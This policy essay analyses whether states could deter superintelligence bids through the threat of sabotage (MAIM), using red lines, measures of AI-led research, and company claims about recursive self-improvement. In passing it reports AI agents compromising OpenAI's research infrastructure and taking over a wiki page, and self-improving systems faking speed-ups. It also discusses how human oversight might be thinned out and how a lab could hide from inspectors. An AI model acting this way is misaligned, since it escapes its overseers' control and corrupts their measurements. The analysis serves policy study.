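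"Reasonable" works as a legal standard largely because courts apply it. A driver can learn what reasonable care means from thousands of earlier cases, a court rather than the injured party decides whether the driver took it, and the driver can appeal. Under MAIM, a frightened rival would be both accuser and judge, with no earlier cases to go by, and the accused state could not appeal before its datacentre was sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja propose constant dialogue to make the lines clearer over time, and say that if talking fails, early and limited sabotage can itself show that a state has crossed one. That might work between governments that trust each other's restraint, but in a crisis over Taiwan the victim could easily mistake the sabotage for the start of a war.

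Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which rivals could at least measure. In September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb. For about a year afterwards Iran kept its stockpile just below that amount, partly by converting some of it into a form harder to enrich further, but went on installing centrifuges. The line worked in the sense that Iran didn't cross it, but it also showed Iran how far it could safely go. AI has no single quantity as closely tied to the danger as enriched uranium is to a bomb.

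Lawyers often combine a vague standard with a safe harbour, a description of conduct that is definitely allowed. States could do the same with AI by keeping the threat against superintelligence bids somewhat vague but promising never to sabotage certain kinds of work. An obvious candidate is running finished models for outside customers, since this would protect the everyday services that Hendrycks and colleagues want to spare. The promise wouldn't cover chips that a company used for its own AI research. Such research wouldn't automatically count as a bid, but rivals could ask for inspections once it took up a large share of the company's computing. The safe harbour would cover most of the AI work at a bank or hospital, while the Commission's programme would fall outside it from the first day. Only part of a leading AI company's work would be covered, and the company could try to cheat by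 having a friendly "customer" do its research.

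## Do gradual gains in capability erase the line?

A leading AI company needs much the same chips, datacentres and programming models whether or not it is trying to build superintelligence. The same chips might run a chatbot for a bank's customers in the afternoon and experiments for the next model at night, when fewer customers are using it. An army could also rent time on them.

This makes it risky to attack the research alone. Oscar Delaney points out in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate over MAIM, that AI infrastructure is closely integrated into economic and military power, so the victim may see an attack on it as a bigger escalation than the attacker intended. A cyberattack meant to stop AI experiments could easily cut off banks and the military as well.

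Each step towards automated research is small. A company lets its AI check code, then write it, then suggest experiments, then run them overnight. A rival that wanted to stop one of these steps would have to risk a war over something barely different from what it tolerated last month. If every step is like this, a government could agree with Hendrycks and colleagues about where the line is and still never find a good moment to enforce it.

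### One slice at a time

Strategists call this salami tactics, which means taking something in steps so small that none is worth a fight. Thomas Schelling, in *Arms and Influence* (1966), gave the example of a child told to stay out of the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about a little, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

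China did something similar in the South China Sea. From late 2013 it dredged sand onto reefs that several countries claim, then built harbours and runways on them. In September 2015 Xi Jinping said in Washington that China did not intend to militarise the islands, but by 2018 it had reportedly put missiles on three of them. The United States protested and sailed warships past, but never came close to fighting over the bases. It might have resisted harder if China had built three air bases all at once.

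Delaney suggests that the United States could do the same with AI by slowly adding computing capacity and enlarging its training runs. If the largest run grew by 10 percent each month, it would be nearly ten times as big after two years, although China would never have seen a monthly increase of more than 10 percent.

To use invented numbers, suppose that sabotaging an American project would do China 10 units of harm, and letting the project finish would do it 100. If that harm came in 20 steps of 5 units each, no single step would be worth sabotaging, even though the whole project would harm China ten times as much as sabotage would. A Chinese government that foresaw all 20 steps should act at once. But it can't be sure the later steps will come, and it could probably act next month with about the same harm to itself, so it waits, and next month it has the same two reasons to wait again.

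A vague threat can still have some effect. Delaney notes that nobody knows exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would. Small steps also take time, and in Powell's bargaining model, shifts in power that are small enough in each period don't cause wars. If AI progress were slow and even, the line would be hard to enforce but also less necessary. The worst case is progress that looks slow and even until shortly before superintelligence.

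### How much AI research do AIs already do?

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some broad and some narrow. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated it on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to an AI working entirely alone. An AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person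 supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it.

The 26 percent is not the share of human labour that Claude has replaced, because people still spend time supervising the tasks Claude leads, and Claude also saves them time on tasks it doesn't lead. The figure doesn't measure how much faster the research goes, either. Claude produced the ratings, and it may misjudge its own contribution.

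Anthropic's figures for code are higher. The company said in its filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90 percent of its code contributions in September. The share had been over 80 percent in May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and in the low single digits before February 2025. Code is easy to count, but it is only part of research. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI wrote 90 percent of their code would still be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

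Thomas Kwa (2026), of the evaluation nonprofit METR, came to a higher estimate. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculated that if the new code was as good as the old, their total research output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The best independent evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, looked at data on unreleased models and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain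 it.

The doubling is uncertain. The new pace was from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It was only 1.4 times the old pace when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

The assessment also does not show that recursive self-improvement has begun. According to a summary on the website Globaia, the gain comes mainly from AI helping human researchers. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life".

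A faster pace doesn't prove that AI is doing the research, either. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best score on its index of capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A foreign intelligence agency might not be able to tell whether a speedup came from a better training method or from automated research.

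### The last few percent

The earlier example about recursion, in which AI worked 100 times as fast as people, relied on Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. For an automated share f of the research and any speed s, the law gives

speed-up = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

With s = 100 again, the results are:

| Share automated (f) | Speed-up | Time to do a year's research |
|---|---|---|
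| 26% | 1.35 | 271 days |
| 50% | 2.0 | 184 days |
| 90% | 9.2 | 40 days |
| 99% | 50 | 7 days |
| 100% | 100 | 4 days |

Raising the automated share of the work from 26 to 27 percent increases the speed-up from 1.35 to 1.36 times. Raising the share from 99 to 100 percent doubles the speed, because the last 1 percent, done by people, takes half the total time.

If the automated share started at 26 percent and rose by two points a month, the company would need 32 months to reach a ninefold speed-up and only five more to reach a hundredfold one. Employees might not notice anything unusual during those five months, since they would be handing over work at the same rate as before.

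This weakens the claim that no step is large enough to justify a response. Steps that hand over equal amounts of work can have very different effects, and a rival could reasonably tolerate the early ones and object strongly to the last. But this unevenness also makes salami tactics more dangerous, because a rival used to nearly three years of harmless steps would have little time to change its mind.

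Anthropic's 26 percent should not be used as f in this formula, and METR's assessment suggests how far off it could be. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, it has raised the pace to about 1.8 times what it was. That would take an automated share of 45 percent if AI does its part of the work 100 times as fast as people (s = 100), or 67 percent if it is only three times as fast. A government would need to know both f and s to tell how close a laboratory was to the steep part of the curve, and nobody has published either.

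There may be no steep part, because the formula counts only the time people and AIs spend working, and research also has to wait for experiments, which need chips. Suppose a fifth of the time is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten. Automating all the other work then makes research only 4.8 times as fast, and automating the last 1 percent of that work adds only 4 percent to the speed.

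Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, contains a guess that staff would have to work about five times as fast for AI progress to double. Under Amdahl's formula, this implies an even tighter limit, because faster work would not shorten three-eighths of the time research takes. Even infinitely fast workers could raise the pace to only 2.7 times its original rate.

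That is probably too strict, because the waiting time isn't fixed. A better researcher learns more from each experiment or gets the answer from a smaller one, and a company can buy more chips. People also cause some of the delays. Once Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, human review became a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. An obvious way for a company in that position to go faster is to let the AI review the code too. As AI does more of the work, each remaining person slows it down more, and leaving them out becomes more tempting.

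METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion, as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). So it is quite possible that research will speed up steeply near the end, but nobody outside the companies has good evidence that it will. Even at the 4.8-fold ceiling, a laboratory could do a year's research in about 11 weeks.

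### A thousand steps or one recursion?

Mazarr expects the power that AI gives to states to grow without a sudden jump at the end. He thinks superintelligence will come through "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer time than some of its advocates suggest, and will arrive in some fields long before others. He argues that biology and strategic decision-making are so complicated that even an enormous gain in intelligence may not bring an enormous gain in results. Where AI does help, scientists still have to validate its discoveries and factories still have to make the products, which could take years. He also thinks developers will need new kinds of model to reach superintelligence, which would make progress even less uniform. On this view, no country would reach a point where it could dominate all the others, so its rivals would never have to choose between attacking and submitting.

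Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion, in which AI research runs by itself, would break this pattern. Critics, including Delaney, had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a decisive lead hard to imagine. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could expand a country's research so quickly that a lead of a few months would become a leap to superintelligence. They still expect this to take months to years, and they think a rival could distinguish a recursion from today's AI-assisted research.

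The two positions are closer than they sound, because progress can be both incremental and very fast. A thousand steps over two years would be more than one a day. By Anthropic's own measure, the share of its research led by Claude rose quickly, though the rise doesn't look like a single event. The share was under 1 percent around the time Mazarr made his argument in early 2026, and about a quarter six months later.

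They are also partly about different things. Mazarr is mostly concerned with power in the world, whereas a recursion is a change in the speed of research. A laboratory could do ten years of research in one year while its country's drone factories kept their usual pace. Mazarr is persuasive about anything that needs a factory or a clinical trial, but less so about cyberweapons, which a state can use almost as soon as an AI has written them. His argument also gives little reason to worry less about losing control of an AI, because that could happen during a recursion that never gave anyone a military advantage.

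Mazarr accepts that leaders who expected a sudden transition might act on that belief even if it was wrong, but he sees little sign of such thinking in either country so far. The newer figures could change that. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and AI plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Like most such forecasts, it extends a short trend a long way, but a Chinese official who took it seriously would not be very reassured by the idea that progress comes in "a thousand incremental steps".

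The distinction that Hendrycks and Khoja draw still holds for now, since by Anthropic's account Claude does none of the research entirely alone. Their red line is a huge fleet of AIs that builds the next generation autonomously. Anthropic already has the fleet, with about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The company hasn't crossed the line because people are still in charge of those agents.

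It is unclear how much the people have to do for this to count. Software screens every action before the agents take it. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those, IT之家 reported. Staff also direct the work and check its results, so they know much more about it than those 50 transcripts show. But a company could go from checking every result to checking one in ten, and then to approving a weekly summary, and say at each stage that humans were in control. This is salami tactics again, though the company might not intend it.

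### Measuring the pace instead

The SAFE AI Act's limits on the pace of AI progress would apply no matter how much of the work people still did. Anthropic's safety policy has a similar line, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company crosses it when capabilities improve, or when it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is plausibly the reason.

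A fixed starting point like this is a good defence against salami tactics. In the example of the growing training runs, China saw nothing alarming because it compared each month with the one before. If it had compared each run with the first, it would have seen a tenfold increase.

But Anthropic has found it difficult to say whether it has crossed its own line, which is research at twice the earlier pace. In its public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that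 the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its filing to go public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

These people had far more information than a rival government would, and most of them were trying to help each other. A Chinese analyst with access only to Anthropic's public models could have concluded that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, and otherwise continued at the same pace. Mowshowitz points out that the steady acceleration is visible only when the unreleased models are included. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance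 or to rule out, and that nearly all the evidence depends on what companies choose to release.

No government could responsibly sabotage a datacentre on the grounds that research there had doubled in speed. The estimate might be wrong by half, and the speed-up might come from a better training method. But the same threshold could work quite well as a reason to send inspectors. If the pace turned out to be slightly less than double, they would only have made an unnecessary visit.

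A line like this doesn't have to mark a natural break. People mature gradually, but eighteen works as a legal age of adulthood because everyone accepts it and anyone can check a date of birth. The United States and China could pick a somewhat arbitrary number, such as twice the earlier pace of research, and agree on what happens when a laboratory reaches it. A higher number could bring stricter duties, such as bringing back human reviewers or pausing a training run. They would have to settle the numbers early, while research was still speeding up slowly enough for inspectors to keep up.

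Inspectors would need more than one number to detect recursive self-improvement. A company could look slow by withholding its best models from tests, or keep staff nominally in charge of work they no longer understood. Inspectors would do better to track all three of the pace of improvement, the share of research that AI leads, and the computing power that AI agents use for research. A company could disguise any one of these fairly easily, but it would struggle to keep all three low during recursive self-improvement. Anthropic already publishes figures on AI's share of its research and on how it divides its computing power, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify its measurements.

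Without inspectors, a rival could be confident only about extreme cases. A laboratory that shut out all outsiders, stopped selling its models and gave nearly all its chips to AI agents working on their successors would be hard to mistake for an ordinary business. Anthropic in late 2026 is far from both that extreme and a company whose researchers write their own code. A foreign government would have to guess about cases in between, and it might guess wrong in either direction.

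## Are the leading AI companies already bidding for superintelligence?

A foreign government that can't inspect an AI laboratory can still read what its owners openly say they want to build. OpenAI has set a date for an automated AI researcher, and Alibaba's chief executive has described how he expects to reach superintelligence. Companies in both countries may therefore already be making the kind of bid for superintelligence that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter. Yet no state is publicly known to have sabotaged any of them.

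### What American companies say they want

According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in October 2025 that by September 2026 the company's AI would be able to help with research about as well as an intern, and that a stronger automated researcher would follow by March 2028. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, posted on 6 September 2026, that it had met the first deadline. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

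OpenAI's figures fit that fairly modest definition. Until June, its research agents ran for less time in total than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human one. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The agents also did very little high-level planning. An intern can need that much help, but a full researcher would have to manage with much less.

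Even the automated researcher that OpenAI plans for 2028 is supposed to work under human supervision. OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and says that getting there quickly isn't necessarily desirable, but it calls progress towards a safe version important for its mission. So OpenAI wants AI that improves itself, provided people can keep control of it.

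*AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a review of research on recursive self-improvement, notes that Anthropic has said it has not reached that point. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has come closer than most to describing what a rival would fear. He wrote in January 2025 that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" for the United States and its allies. Hendrycks and Khoja quote him as evidence that most frontier companies are planning for an intelligence recursion.

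Google DeepMind has used AI to improve parts of its own work since at least May 2025. In its AlphaEvolve system, the Gemini model proposes algorithms and the system keeps those that do best in automatic tests. Google has applied it to datacentre scheduling, chip design and AI training, according to 虎嗅网's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026). Google DeepMind's researchers have also written about what might follow human-level AI, including the idea that 100 million such AIs could together amount to a superintelligence, according to DeepTech深科技's *DeepMind最新推演：AGI并非终点* (2026), though studying how superintelligence might arise doesn't mean the company is trying to build it.

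Microsoft uses "superintelligence" more narrowly. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 and promised a "humanist" superintelligence with limited autonomy, aimed at problems such as medical diagnosis. An AI that was superb only at diagnosis would not be a superintelligence as Hendrycks and colleagues define it.

Safe Superintelligence has the plainest aim. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 with "one goal and one product", and at first he planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. By November 2025 he was less sure about waiting that long to sell anything. The company probably has far less computing power than OpenAI or Google. A rival that judged companies by capability rather than declared aims would worry more about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google than about Safe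 Superintelligence.

### Alexandr Wang's move to Meta

Wang left Scale AI in June 2025 to become Meta's first chief AI officer, three months after he and his co-authors posted *Superintelligence Strategy*. He also leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to the company's page *Alexandr Wang*, and still held both positions in late November 2026. As part of the move, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 percent stake in Scale AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *'Superintelligence is arriving'*.

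At first, Meta's use of "superintelligence" looked like branding. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg's founding memo for the new division promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" and put the company's product teams in it. That August, analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors saw superintelligent models as a way to sell more ads. In January 2026 Zuckerberg told investors to expect a big year for "delivering personal superintelligence". It is very unlikely he meant that Meta would deliver AI vastly better than humans at nearly everything within twelve months.

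Wang now seems to use "superintelligence" in a sense much closer to the definition in his own paper. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Wang responded on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. After a backlash he added that "this path is not inevitable". As evidence of restraint, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Zuckerberg wanted most computing power to go to customers instead of self-improving AI.

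His job doesn't flatly contradict the paper, which never asked companies to stop building better models. But he now runs one of the laboratories that could start the recursion he warns about, and it is under enormous pressure to succeed. Meta expects to spend $135 billion to $145 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Meta's finance chief warned failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

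Zuckerberg's idea of devoting most computing power to customers is more useful to a worried rival than a general promise to be careful, because an inspector could check it. But it would still allow a lot of AI research. If Meta had a million chips, it could use 51 percent of them for customers and the other 490,000 for research, nearly five times as many as xAI had at its first big site in 2024.

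### The same goal in China

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said at a conference in September 2025 that artificial general intelligence was only a starting point and that AI would later become a superintelligence able to improve itself, according to 北京商报's *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款* (2026). At the same conference a year later, he named recursive self-improvement as the way to get there. 李 (2026) reported from the event in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that Alibaba plans to make later versions of its Qwen model much larger to move towards superintelligence.

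Alibaba also described an experiment that sounds a lot like an intelligence recursion. It said Qwen3.8-Max had worked on improving itself for more than a month with no human participation. The model set up its own training process, made training data, designed experiments and looked for its own weaknesses, completing 33 useful rounds. The new version scored 45 on an independent index of AI models, up from 40, though other training methods contributed to the gain.

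If Alibaba's claim is literally true, the company has crossed the line that Hendrycks and colleagues care about most, though only for a month and with a single model. But it would be surprising if Alibaba had got so much further than Anthropic, where people still supervise all the research, so it probably means that nobody intervened once its staff had chosen the goal, the tests and the budget. Two days before the conference, 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026) carried an interview with Qu Ao, a former ByteDance researcher, who said that only parts of the loop work so far and that recursive self-improvement was still something of a gimmick.

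In a notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, described a plan for "fully self-training", in which each generation of its GLM model would build the environments where the next one trains. The models would also produce training data and help speed up the computers they run on. "Fully" is an exaggeration, since people will still spot-check the data, according to the notice. Zhipu was raising about HK$39.3 billion and set aside about 60 percent, according to 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. That share also has to pay for the next model and ordinary computing infrastructure, though some Chinese reports described all of it as a bet on recursive self-improvement.

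Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, was more careful, writing on 17 September that the company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that the smallest version of the loop already existed. *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (吕, 2026) reports that an agent running on GLM-5.3 did most of the work of roughly tripling the speed of the system that serves a related model. People still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change, according to *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (凤凰网, 2026). By November, Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to artificial general intelligence and warning that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

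In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but not AI far beyond it. Alibaba is an obvious exception, at least in its speeches.

### Do these projects count as bids?

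A superintelligence bid is a project that tries to reach superintelligence ahead of all rivals, whether a state or a company runs it. Safe Superintelligence and Alibaba say they are trying to reach superintelligence, whether or not they aim to get there first. OpenAI aims to automate research, which would take it most of the way to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can't base their national security on the hope that these companies are wrong about what automated research will do.

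A rival also has to consider what a company could do next. If OpenAI has an AI researcher in 2028 that works well under supervision, the company could start recursive self-improvement by removing the supervisors. That change would require no new chips or construction and might take only a day.

But a country or company that could do something quickly may still not do it. Japan has tonnes of separated plutonium and engineers who could turn it into bombs. Its neighbours tolerate this, partly because international inspectors track the material. An AI company with a supervised researcher would be in a similar position, but without inspectors.

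The companies are in business to make money, but this doesn't settle whether they are bidding for superintelligence, because whoever reached it first could expect to make a great deal. Google DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, reportedly said in August that AI revenue didn't yet cover the industry's investment, and that the investment was a bet on AI able to design its successors. The report comes from an anonymous commentary, 虎嗅网's *AI 自我改进的底层逻辑* (2026), so it is weak evidence of his exact words. If the report is right, profit is one reason for trying to build AI that can design its successors.

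Selling access is more reassuring, since a state that wanted a monopoly on powerful AI would be unlikely to sell access to it. Alibaba goes further and gives many of its models away. People have downloaded its open Qwen models more than three billion times, according to 浙江日报's *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用* (2026). American companies are less reassuring to China. Anthropic, for example, stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. And any company can sell one model while keeping a better one for its own research.

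All of these companies also say that people are still in charge. For now they have to be, because AI systems that improve themselves tend to cheat. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes an experiment by the start-up Weco in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting another's code and beat a version that engineers had tuned for two years. The experiment also produced some fake speed-ups, so people have to set tests that the AI can't see and decide what counts as an improvement. This need for supervision makes recursive self-improvement less likely today, but a company that supervises its AI because it has to may stop once the AI gets better at checking its own work.

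OpenAI's behaviour last summer is better evidence of restraint. On 20 July, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down part of its training system. It then paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. A company determined to win regardless of the risks would probably not have done that. But OpenAI kept most of the affected chips in use when it put new restrictions on its Astra model in August. Astra-class models' share of the chips fell by 59 percent over the following week, and work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI had also failed to disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page, according to Fortune (2026), so a Chinese analyst would have reason to doubt that the company's own posts were complete.

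On the evidence so far, no company has started a recursion as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, except possibly Alibaba in a month-long experiment, and that case is doubtful. OpenAI, Alibaba and Zhipu are openly trying to build what they would need to start one. A rival would be right to treat their work as preparation for a possible bid, and would have good reason to ask for inspections but little reason to attack.

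### When is a government responsible for a company?

Under international law, a state is not usually responsible for what its companies do. The main exceptions, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, are conduct that the state directs or controls and conduct that it adopts as its own.

It is hard to prove that a government controls a private group. The United States paid, armed and trained the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the International Court of Justice decided in 1986 that the United States was not responsible for all their abuses, because it did not control the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a Pentagon contract does not make a company's research an act of the American government.

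A state can also become responsible for private acts with less involvement, by adopting them as its own. In 1979 Iranian students occupied the American embassy in Tehran, apparently without orders, and the International Court of Justice held Iran responsible from the time its leaders endorsed the occupation. Donald Trump's boast that the United States was leading the contest for superintelligence "by a lot" came a little closer to such an endorsement, although he was praising an industry rather than taking charge of a project.

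A state can also be responsible for failing to prevent harm. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged land across the border in Washington State, and in 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible. If an AI escaped from an American company and damaged Chinese hospitals, Beijing could make a similar case. But that case wouldn't help Beijing while the project was still only a possible danger.

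The two countries could agree on a stricter rule, as the superpowers did for space. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a government is responsible for its companies' activities in space and has to authorise and supervise them.

A frightened government would probably care less about the law than about whether the other government could stop the company. The US government has loose control over its AI companies. On 29 September 2026 the White House got OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia to sign a voluntary safety agreement, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). China has a firmer hold on its companies. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to assist with intelligence work, and Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, is building a system of stable funding for basic AI research. Few people in Washington would believe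 that Beijing could not stop Alibaba.

A government might also leave an AI company alone for years, then take it over the week it builds superintelligence. A rival that waited for proof of state control could therefore act too late. But if it treated every company as state-controlled, it would threaten the ordinary commerce that Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect.

A reasonable middle course would be to hold a government responsible once it knows about a dangerous project, has the power to stop it and refuses to let anyone inspect it. Because the government could then act, it would have something to gain by giving in to a threat.

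### Why is there no known sabotage?

The lack of known attacks does not prove that deterrence works. If fear of sabotage were holding companies back, some of them would probably be slowing down because of it. OpenAI attributes its caution to concerns about safety, human control and democratic choice, and it is keeping to its 2028 target.

Foreign governments may not believe the companies. According to ChinaTechNews, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that heavy AI spending had done little for productivity outside the technology sector. When Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", China's foreign ministry mildly replied that it attached importance to the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). But that disbelief may be fading. In November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned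 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

Governments may also take the companies seriously but believe they haven't crossed a red line, since people still supervise the research. Or they may fear retaliation. If the American government caught China wrecking a datacentre in Texas, it could attack China's own large datacentres. A state a few months behind may also prefer to copy a rival's advances rather than destroy them.

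Secret sabotage is hard to rule out. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant for at least several months before outside researchers discovered it in 2010. Iranian engineers reportedly blamed faulty parts and one another. A few deliberate failures might also go unnoticed in a large AI training run, because such runs break down often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours.

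Suppose that an observer starts out seeing a 20 percent chance that some state is secretly sabotaging a leading laboratory. Suppose also that such a campaign would have had a 30 percent chance of becoming public by now. Having heard nothing, the observer should lower the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.7)/(0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

So silence should reduce the observer's suspicion only from 20 to 15 percent. (Both starting figures are invented.)

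Other observations would help more:

| Possible reason for the silence | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Rivals don't believe the companies | Leaders treat superintelligence as marketing, and their spies pay little attention to AI laboratories |
| Rivals see no line crossed | They ask for inspections or announce a threshold, and react when a company stops supervising its AI |
| Rivals fear retaliation | They break into laboratories' networks without damaging anything, or sabotage projects only in weaker countries |
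| Rivals would rather copy | Theft of models and methods increases, and threats begin when a laboratory shuts the thieves out |
| Rivals are already attacking in secret | The most advanced training runs fail more often than ordinary runs of the same size, and leaks or indictments follow |

Most of this evidence would be secret, and some of it would fit more than one explanation. For example, a spy who breaks into a laboratory to copy its model may leave the same traces as one preparing to sabotage it.

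The Chinese company Alibaba publicly claimed that its AI had improved itself for a month with no human participation, and the United States made no known threat in response. This was a small test of the American response, and officials may have discounted the claim, as Qu's comments suggest they should have. A more revealing test would be for a leading laboratory to clearly take people out of its research and let outsiders confirm it. If its rivals still did nothing visible, we could rule out that they were waiting for a laboratory to take that step.

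## Would the threat of sabotage keep rivals on the tolerated side of the line?

If China threatened to sabotage any American bid for superintelligence, the threat would keep American laboratories to ordinary AI work only if Washington believed that China would notice a bid, would dare to respond, could ruin the project, and would otherwise leave American AI alone. The last condition is easy to overlook. Schelling pointed out that a gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" is implicitly promising not to shoot if the other person stops.

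In the earlier model of a bid, q was the chance that rivals would sabotage it. That chance is the product of several others. If China were 80 percent likely to notice in time, 70 percent likely to dare to act and 70 percent likely to do enough damage, q would be only 0.39. In the earlier examples, that was enough to deter a state fairly content with the status quo, but not one losing the tolerated competition.

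### Would a rival notice a bid?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country could watch the other well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that spies would concentrate on chips, computing power and datacentres because these are easiest to count. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, but satellites can't photograph them. His example is DeepSeek's R1, which cost much less to develop than leading American models. It surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations, even though DeepSeek published its methods.

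The work is also spread across many laboratories. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models, and several more in allied European countries. He thinks sabotage would be easier for China than for the United States, because security at Western laboratories is lax and Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although many of them publish their models. If so, q is higher for an American bid than for a Chinese one, and the threat of sabotage deters the United States more than China.

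Closer surveillance could make matters worse. A spy who can see how far a laboratory has progressed can usually steal its methods too, so the laboratory has good reason to keep spies out. A state that fears sabotage also has reason to pretend it is further behind than it is.

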